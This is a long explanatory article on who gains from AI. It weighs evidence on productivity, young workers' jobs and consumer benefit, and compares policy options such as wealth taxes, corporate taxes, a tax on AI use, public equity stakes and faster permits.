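The assistant narrowed the gap between strong and weak workers, as City Journal would hope. But the study measured productivity, and a company that gets 15% more work from its agents doesn't have to raise their pay. The assistant was also trained partly on the best agents' conversations, which let the company share their expertise with everyone else. If that makes the best agents easier to replace, they may find it harder to ask for a raise.

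A tool that helps the beginners a company hires can also reduce the number it needs, so other beginners may never get to use it. In some occupations, including customer service, employment of young Americans has fallen while employment of older workers has been steadier, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. If demand for customer support stays the same and each agent handles 15% more problems, a company that needed 115 agents now needs only 100.

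AI helped stronger users more in an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Nicholas Otis and colleagues, reports the results of giving some of the owners an AI mentor they could ask for advice over WhatsApp. The mentor made almost no difference on average. Owners whose businesses had been doing well improved their results by about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse.

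The difference may come from the kind of help people needed. A support agent receives a suggested answer to a specific question and can see at once whether the customer is satisfied. A shop owner who asks how to increase sales may get ten plausible ideas, must work out which ones suit the shop, and can try only a few. Even if AI gives small businesses cheap expert advice, some owners may still need help deciding how to use it.

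### What consumers gain

People who own no AI shares can still benefit from using AI. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI was worth about $97 billion to American consumers in 2024, beyond anything they paid for it. They asked people how much they would want to be paid to give up these tools for a month. The average answer was about $98, and roughly 82 million American adults used the tools.

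The benefit is large because many people use AI without paying, but official GDP figures mostly leave it out. A family that uses a free chatbot to understand a lease may save $200 on a lawyer, and GDP falls because the lawyer earns less. This supports City Journal's argument, since a poor family can use the same free service as a rich one.

But this kind of benefit doesn't make wealth less concentrated. A chatbot may be worth $98 a month to someone, but they can't use that value to pay rent or save for retirement. Free access to AI would also fall far short of compensating someone who loses a $50,000 job to it.

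Consumers could also gain if companies used AI to cut costs and then lowered their prices. Genre and Parpais (2026) reported on a survey in which 31% of the French firms using generative AI had already seen productivity gains. Firms expected larger gains and a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years, but no significant fall in their prices. Competition may force firms to lower prices later. Until then, more of the savings would go to owners, or to workers who can bargain for higher pay.

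### How both sides can be right

Owners' income can grow much faster than workers' even when workers also become better off. Suppose workers receive 57% of the country's income. AI then raises total income by 7%, as in the Goldman Sachs forecast that City Journal cites, and workers' share falls to 55%. Workers' total income rises by about 3%, while everyone else's rises by 12%.

In that example, workers as a group gain unless their share falls below about 53.3%. If AI raised income by only 1%, as Acemoglu expected, they would lose if their share fell below 56.4%. The larger the gains from AI, the more likely it is that City Journal and Warren are both right. But workers' total income can rise even if some of them lose a lot. For example, experienced engineers could gain more than graduates who can't find work lose.

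The history of technology partly supports City Journal's argument. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that consumers received most of the rest. But even a small share can create billionaires if the total is large enough. If AI produced $1 trillion of value a year, its developers would receive $20 billion a year at that rate.

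AI companies may keep more than 2%, because few competitors can afford the largest data centers. The distribution of AI's gains depends more on competition than on the number of users. If ten companies offer equally good models, a law firm can switch whenever one raises its price, so most of the benefit goes to the firm and its clients. If only one company has a model good enough for the work, that company can charge nearly as much as the firm saves. Wider use would then increase the company's profits and its owners' wealth.

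This is a problem for City Journal's claim that wide use will spread the gains by itself. A tax that made data centers too expensive for small competitors would make the problem worse. But encouraging people to use AI wouldn't create competition either, and it would bring more revenue to the companies already ahead.

Future findings could favor either side, as the table shows.

| What to measure | Would favor Warren | Would favor City Journal |
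|---|---|---|
| AI companies' profits | Profits grow faster than use | Competition lowers prices as use grows |
| Labor's share | Falls more in industries that use AI heavily, and total pay falls there too | Holds steady, or total pay rises despite a smaller share |
| Young workers | The hiring gap remains after allowing for education and spreads to older workers | Companies create new entry-level jobs and the gap closes |
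| Pay | Companies keep the gains while low earners' pay slows | Workers who become more productive get raises |
| Consumers | Companies keep their prices high | Prices fall where AI cuts costs |

The hiring gap already shows faint signs of spreading to slightly older workers. Among people aged 26 to 30 in the ADP data, employment in the second most exposed group of occupations fell by about 6 percentage points relative to the least exposed. In the most exposed group, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance, which is odd if AI is the cause. Stanford now updates its main figures every month, so a much larger effect on workers in their late twenties, if one develops, should show up well before anyone can tell whether AI has changed labor's share of income.

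## Can AI's gains be shared without taxing data centers?

Instead of taxing data centers, Congress could share AI's gains by taxing fortunes, profits or gains on shares, or by giving the public shares in AI companies. City Journal puts growth first and distribution later. Several of these policies fit that order because they collect money only after someone has made it. But the policies that reach the largest fortunes have legal and practical problems, and free-market writers prefer policies that would mostly not reach them.

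In August, the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a left-leaning research group in Washington, compared the federal options in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026). Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel discuss stronger versions of existing taxes, new taxes on the harms AI causes, and taxes that companies would pay in their own shares. They don't recommend a particular plan, but they consider stronger income and corporate taxes the minimum. They think an energy tax like Warren's would encourage companies to use more efficient computers.

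### A yearly tax on fortunes

Warren introduced a new wealth-tax bill in March, two months before her essay in Time. The *Ultra-Millionaire Tax Act of 2026* (Warren, Jayapal and Boyle, 2026) would impose a yearly tax of 2% on a household's net worth between $50 million and $1 billion, and 3% on anything above that. A founder with $1 billion would owe $19 million a year, and one with $10 billion would owe $289 million. The tax would apply to about 260,000 households and wouldn't change the price of electricity, chips or AI services.

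It would also raise far more than an energy tax. Saez and Zucman (2026), Berkeley economists who estimated the bill's revenue for Warren, expect $514 billion in the first year and $6.2 trillion over ten years. The first-year figure is about 290 times what Salinas expects from her bill. They had estimated $3 trillion for Warren's 2021 bill, which had similar rates, according to The American Prospect (2026). The estimate doubled largely because the fortunes had grown, and Saez and Zucman assume they will keep growing by 4% a year. If AI shares crashed, as Warren fears, revenue could fall just as laid-off workers needed help.

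The estimate also depends on how much tax rich people would avoid. Saez and Zucman assume 15%, based on the average of studies from four countries. In Sweden and Denmark, a 1% wealth tax reduced the wealth people reported by less than 1%. In Colombia the reduction was 2% to 3%, and in Switzerland it was 23% to 34%. Nearly all of the 15% comes from the Swiss study, which they trust least because it extrapolates from very small differences in tax rates. Without that study, the average would be about 2%. If Americans reacted like the Swiss, the tax would raise about half as much, or roughly $3 trillion.

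AI companies are particularly hard to value. Someone whose only wealth was 1% of Anthropic would have owed about $11 million in tax at the company's March 2025 valuation and $103 million at its valuation eleven months later, and might not have been able to sell any shares. The bill would give the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) $100 billion and new ways to value such assets, and would require it to audit at least 30% of the people who owe the tax. Congress could also let owners of private companies pay in shares, so that nobody had to find a buyer or argue about the price.

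Founders who sold shares to pay the tax would gradually lose control of their companies. A billionaire whose shares cost almost nothing to acquire would have to sell about 3.9% of them each year to pay a 3% annual tax, because the sale is also subject to capital gains tax. After ten years, the founder would have about two-thirds of the original shares. If the share price doubled in that time, the remaining shares would still be worth more than the entire holding was at the start.

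The Constitution is a more serious obstacle. It requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, and the Sixteenth Amendment exempts only taxes on income. If a wealth tax counts as direct, two states with equal populations would have to pay the same total, so a state with a tenth of the other's taxable wealth would need a rate ten times as high. Supporters argue that the founders meant "direct" to cover little more than taxes on land and taxes of a fixed amount per person. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld a tax on undistributed foreign profits but declined to rule on wealth taxes. Four justices wrote that a gain must be realized, usually through a sale, before it counts as income.

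The bill, S. 4246, went to the Senate Finance Committee in March. wtfvote.us's *Ultra-Millionaire Tax Act of 2026* (2026) listed no vote on it. Reason's *The Hidden Costs of Elizabeth Warren's 'Ultra-Millionaire' Tax* (2026) called the bill part of a campaign to "confiscate wealth."

### California's billionaire tax

In November, California voters rejected Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. The vote was 52.8% to 47.2% in the count reported by Hwang (2026) in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*. The health-care union behind the measure had expected it to raise $100 billion.

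City Journal had argued since March that the proposal was driving away the people it would tax. It reported that six rich residents, including the Google founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had removed an estimated $536 billion from the state's tax base by January 1, and it cited a study that put the likely revenue at about $40 billion. The departures removed about a quarter of the taxable wealth, which alone would have reduced a $100 billion revenue estimate to about $75 billion, so the study must have assumed other losses or a lower starting figure.

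Most rich people don't move that readily. CBS News' *As wealth taxes gain traction, Warren proposes levy on the ultra-rich* cites Stanford research in which 2.4% of households earning at least $1 million moved to another state, compared with 2.9% of the general population. But a billionaire tax depends on a few people, so a handful of departures can greatly reduce its revenue even if few millionaires move.

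That makes California a poor guide to how much a federal wealth tax would raise. A billionaire can escape a California tax by moving to Texas, but Americans owe federal tax wherever they live. Under Warren's bill, anyone who gave up citizenship would owe 40% of their net worth above $50 million. For someone with $10 billion, that would equal nearly 14 years of the annual wealth tax.

California is a better guide to the politics. Opponents of its billionaire tax outspent supporters by more than ten to one, and Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, also opposed it. Economists at Stanford's Hoover Institution argued that a one-time tax wouldn't fix a lasting budget problem. State revenue had risen 55% since 2019 while spending had risen 68%, according to the institution's *The Billionaire Tax and California's Budget Problems* (2026). The objection to a one-time tax doesn't apply to Warren's tax,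 which people would pay every year.

Voters also narrowly passed the billionaire-backed Proposition 42. It bars the state from taxing financial assets in the future, and only another ballot measure can undo it, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). The union plans to try again in 2028. *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) describes the new law as an obstacle to that effort, but the law doesn't limit Congress.

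The same voters agreed to keep higher tax rates on individual incomes above $371,000. Washington voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income over $1 million, and Colorado voters approved a rate of 8.4%. Voters in these states seem more willing to tax high incomes than wealth. But an income tax doesn't cover a founder's gains on unsold shares, however large.

### Capital gains and corporate profits

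Warren's proposal to raise capital gains taxes would have the same weakness if Congress changed only the rate. Wamhoff and colleagues note that gains still untaxed when the owner dies are never subject to capital gains tax. If a founder leaves shares worth $1 billion that cost almost nothing, the heirs can sell them the next day without owing that tax. The founder would have owed about $238 million on the same sale. The estate may owe a separate estate tax, but wealthy families often reduce it through trusts.

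Senator Wyden's Billionaires Income Tax Act would tax the gains on publicly traded shares every year. Owners of private companies could wait until they sold but would then pay extra for the delay. If a founder's traded shares rose from $1 billion to $1.5 billion in a year, the tax at today's top rate would be about $119 million. The tax would reach the fortunes Warren describes, but it raises the same constitutional question as a wealth tax. Wamhoff and colleagues acknowledge such legal problems and want a stronger corporate tax as a backup. Taxing gains only at death would avoid annual bills, but the money would arrive too slowly to help many people who lose their jobs in 2027.

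Congress can design a higher corporate tax to fall mainly on economic rent. Otherwise, the tax could discourage investment, as City Journal fears, because companies would keep less of the profit from each new data center. Suppose the rate rises from 21% to 28% and companies can still deduct the full cost of equipment immediately. A $100,000 machine that brings in $110,000 a year later would still earn the company 10% after tax, as it does at 21%, so a project that was barely worthwhile before would still be worthwhile.

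The government profits from the projects that do much better. If the machine brings in $150,000 instead, the government gives up $28,000 in tax when the company buys it and collects $42,000 a year later. That is $11,200 more than the $30,800 it needed to earn 10% on its $28,000. The extra $11,200 is 28% of the $40,000 that the company earned beyond a normal return.

Current law only partly works this way. Companies deduct the cost of buildings slowly, and those without profits must wait to use their deductions. Companies that borrow get an extra benefit because they can deduct interest. Wamhoff and colleagues would sharply limit the interest deduction, and they note that even many supporters of immediate deductions worry about letting companies deduct interest as well. They also want to stop companies from shifting profits to low-tax countries, which technology companies have been particularly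 good at.

They would go further and end the immediate deduction. In their example, a company that buys a $500,000 machine can deduct the whole cost in the first year, while one that pays a worker $50,000 a year for ten years deducts the wages over the decade. But the machine gets better tax treatment only if the company buys it on credit. A company that pays cash deducts the machine when it pays for it, just as it does with wages. Limiting the deduction for interest would therefore deal with much of the problem while protecting companies that invest their own money.

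The Congressional Budget Office has estimated that each percentage point added to the corporate tax rate would raise roughly $14 billion a year. A seven-point increase would raise about $95 billion, more than 50 times what Salinas expects. Every profitable corporation would pay, including retailers and banks. An AI company would owe nothing until it made a profit, though its founder could already be a billionaire.

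### Casar's tax on AI use

Representative Greg Casar wants to tax AI companies before they make a profit. He would tax AI providers on the number of tokens and the computing power behind them, with a higher rate on AI used by big corporations. Companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers. The tax would pay for a jobs program inspired by the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of Americans during the Depression.

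This plan conflicts more directly with City Journal's than any of the others do. Casar accepts that the tax may slow adoption and calls that "a feature as much as a bug," because workers would have more time to adapt. He says he isn't interested in a race with China in which workers in both countries lose. But the tax wouldn't apply directly to anyone's fortune, and if providers passed it on to their customers, AI founders might lose very little.

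Measurement would also be difficult. Wamhoff and colleagues point out that two models can count different numbers of tokens in the same request and that companies can change how they count. A flat rate per token would raise the price of cheap models far more, proportionally, than that of expensive ones. At $1 per million tokens, a simple model that costs 10 cents per million would become 11 times as expensive, while one that costs $20 would become only 5% more expensive. Casar's plan to count computing power as well would reduce both problems but make the tax harder to calculate.

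Casar would adjust the tax rate to pay for as many jobs as AI eliminates. His model is the Universal Service Fund, which charges telephone companies to subsidize service for poor households and resets the charge every quarter. That charge rose from below 10% of the relevant revenue in the early 2000s to above 30% in the 2020s, because spending grew and then customers moved to services the charge didn't cover. Casar's tax rate could climb in the same way if companies moved their AI use abroad or onto their own computers.

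An adjustable rate could at least stay low if the layoffs never came. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely. Casar answers such doubts by saying he would rather prepare for a crisis that doesn't happen. Linking the tax to actual layoffs would be harder. A call center that replaces its staff with chatbots is an easy case, but a law firm may just hire fewer paralegals, and a new competitor may never have employed any.

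Casar described the plan in an op-ed in May but did not give a rate. Roll Call found in June that AI bills in Congress had little momentum. Mallory McMorrow, a Democratic state senator in Michigan, has proposed a similar tax on businesses' use of AI to fund apprenticeships.

### Public ownership

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the largest AI companies to pay a one-time tax of 50% in their own stock. A founder who owned 10% of a company would end up with about 5% if every shareholder gave up the same proportion. The stock would go into a fund worth $7 trillion at current prices, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The fund would start by paying out 5% a year, or a little over $1,000 per American.

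Some AI companies have no profits to distribute, so the fund might have to sell shares to make these payments. If it sold 5% of its shares every year and prices didn't rise, it would shrink by about 40% in ten years. If share prices fell, the public's dividends would fall too, because the public would own half the stock, though Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses.

Sanders wants the public to gain influence over AI companies as well as money. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and could block decisions it thought would hurt Americans. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that the tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in receipts from AI models, data centers, computing infrastructure or robotics. Companies that also had other businesses would have 90 days to separate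 from them.

Although a company would pay only once, the tax could discourage new investment. The 90 days can begin when a company first meets the definition, which suggests that start-ups would owe the tax once they grew large enough. Suppose investors put $100 million into a group of start-ups and expect $150 million back, nearly all of it from the few that become large. If the government took half of each of those companies, the investors would get back about $75 million, so they wouldn't invest. City Journal's objection is much stronger against this tax than against a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour.

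Critics quoted by The Center Square said Sanders's bill would send companies overseas, although it includes rules meant to stop them from avoiding the tax by reincorporating abroad. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute doubts the government could stay neutral while owning part of AI companies, because it also buys from them, investigates them and may prosecute them. He also argues that the funds in Norway and Alaska invest money from natural resources those governments already owned or controlled. Sanders answers that AI was built from humanity's collective knowledge and creative work, so the public has a claim on it as well. He introduced the bill on June 18, and Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, judged it unlikely to become law under Republicans.

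President Trump has supported a much smaller version. He said in June that making the public partners in AI companies "would be a beautiful thing," and supporters were discussing stakes of 1% to 5%, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). OpenAI then suggested giving the government a 5% stake in the company and hoped other AI companies would do the same. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported in July that the talks were very preliminary, and Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic hadn't indicated they would take part.

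A voluntary 5% stake would do little to discourage investment, but it would barely reduce large fortunes because founders would keep 95% of their holdings. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, the stake would be worth $25 billion, or about $73 per American. It would also give the government a financial interest in letting OpenAI release its models. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that AI companies may want government ownership as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit.

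The administration would also need somewhere to put the shares. Trump ordered plans for a national wealth fund in February 2025, but DeHaven says that no formal fund exists and that an executive order can't create one. OpenAI's proposal mentioned Trump Accounts, the government's new investment accounts for children. By law, those can hold only broad funds that track the American stock market, according to the White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America's Kids* (2025). Congress would have to change that rule before the accounts could hold a private company's shares directly. But once an AI company is publicly traded and joins an index that those funds track, children with accounts will own a little of it without any new law.

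### Faster permits

City Journal wants policy to make AI cheaper and more plentiful. Congress has already done part of this with the law Trump signed on December 3, which aims to speed up permits for energy projects. A month's wait for power can cost a finished data center about as much as seven years of a 1-cent tax, so faster permits could more than make up for a modest tax.

Faster permits and grid connections could also spread some of AI's gains. If more companies could get connections, competition would reduce the extra profits of those that already have them and lower prices for customers. But the largest companies may be best placed to use the new connections, and faster permits wouldn't provide money to people who have lost their jobs.

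Critics usually object that shorter reviews give people less chance to stop a harmful project, and many Democrats opposed the December law for that reason. Supporters reply that delay also causes harm, including by holding up solar farms and power lines that would reduce pollution. Even with federal permits, a county can still refuse to let a company build a data center.

Alfredo Rodriguez, a Republican communications consultant, would add nuclear power, cut corporate taxes and loosen regulation. In the Washington Examiner's *Why both parties must step back to let AI innovate* (2026), he rejects both Sanders's plan and Trump's fund as interference in the market. He partly shares Warren's worry that a few companies will control AI, but he blames regulations that large companies can afford to follow and start-ups can't. But lower corporate taxes would help large, profitable companies more than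 start-ups that don't yet owe any.

### Helping workers change jobs

In its April editorial, Bloomberg opposed taxing AI but proposed several ways to help workers adapt. One was to relax occupational licensing, the rules that require a government license for certain jobs. About a fifth of American workers hold a license. In some states, a laid-off office worker who wanted to cut hair would need up to 1,500 hours of training, or more than eight months of full-time study.

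Looser licensing rules could also help AI spread. A nurse practitioner with a good diagnostic tool might be able to do work that a state reserves for doctors. Allowing this would expand care without a tax and could raise nurses' pay. Doctors would face more competition, and patients could be hurt if states relaxed the rules too far. A state can reduce that risk by keeping the exam when it cuts the required hours of training. States set most of these rules, so reform would have to pass in many legislatures.

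Bloomberg also wants to change unemployment insurance, because it discourages employers from hiring people they may not keep. States charge companies more for this insurance after layoffs. Ending that penalty would make it less risky to hire a graduate, but it would also make it cheaper to replace workers with AI. Congress could waive the penalty for layoffs in an employee's first year and keep it for later ones.

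The editorial's other main proposal is a larger earned income tax credit, which adds to the incomes of people with low wages. A worker without children now gets less than $700 a year from it. An extra $1,000 for 10 million workers would cost $10 billion a year, nearly six times what Salinas expects her tax to raise. The larger credit would help someone who moved from a $50,000 office job to a $20,000 shop job, but it would pay nothing to people without work. Employers might keep part of the benefit by offering lower wages.

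These policies need money, and Bloomberg would move taxes from wages toward consumption. That could pay for help without taxing what data centers buy, but poorer households spend a larger share of their income, so they would need some of the revenue back. America's experience after the China shock gives Warren reason to doubt that help will arrive later. Congress let the federal program for workers displaced by imports lapse in 2022, so the program stopped accepting new groups of workers.

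### Combinations that could satisfy both sides

| Option | Effect on the cost of AI | Reaches founders' fortunes? | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren's wealth tax | Little direct effect | Yes | Sent to Senate committee in March |
| Tax on unsold gains, yearly or at death | Little direct effect | Yes | Proposed |
| Higher corporate tax with full deductions for equipment | Small | Indirectly | Proposed |
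| Casar's tax on AI use | Raises it deliberately | Indirectly | Op-ed in May, no rate |
| Sanders's stock tax | Could deter investment | Yes | Bill introduced in June |
| Voluntary 5% stake | Very small | Slightly | Early talks reported in July |
| Faster permits | Lowers it | Only by increasing competition | Federal law signed December 3 |
| Licensing reform and help for workers | None or slightly lower | No | Mostly proposals |

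Faster permits and a tax on gains at death would work well together. A tax that heirs may owe in 50 years is unlikely to deter a 30-year-old from starting an AI company, and it would fall directly on the fortunes Warren describes. Congress could borrow to help workers now and repay some of the money as those taxes came in. Some people in the industry might accept such a tax. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January that extreme inequality would justify a "more robust tax policy." He warned billionaires that they would get a version "designed by a mob" if they didn't support a good one.

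A higher corporate tax would raise money sooner. Congress could raise the rate while keeping the immediate deduction for equipment and limiting the deduction for interest. An ordinary data center built with a company's own money would then be about as worthwhile as before, and the government would collect more from the most profitable ones. The revenue could pay for retraining, wage credits and better unemployment benefits, though not for everything on Warren's list.

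City Journal objects to taxes that lower the return on investment, and this plan would lower it for the most successful projects. In September, Warren questioned the deduction that would protect less successful projects. For both to support the plan, the magazine would have to accept a higher tax on large profits, and Warren would have to let Meta keep writing off its servers in the year it buys them.
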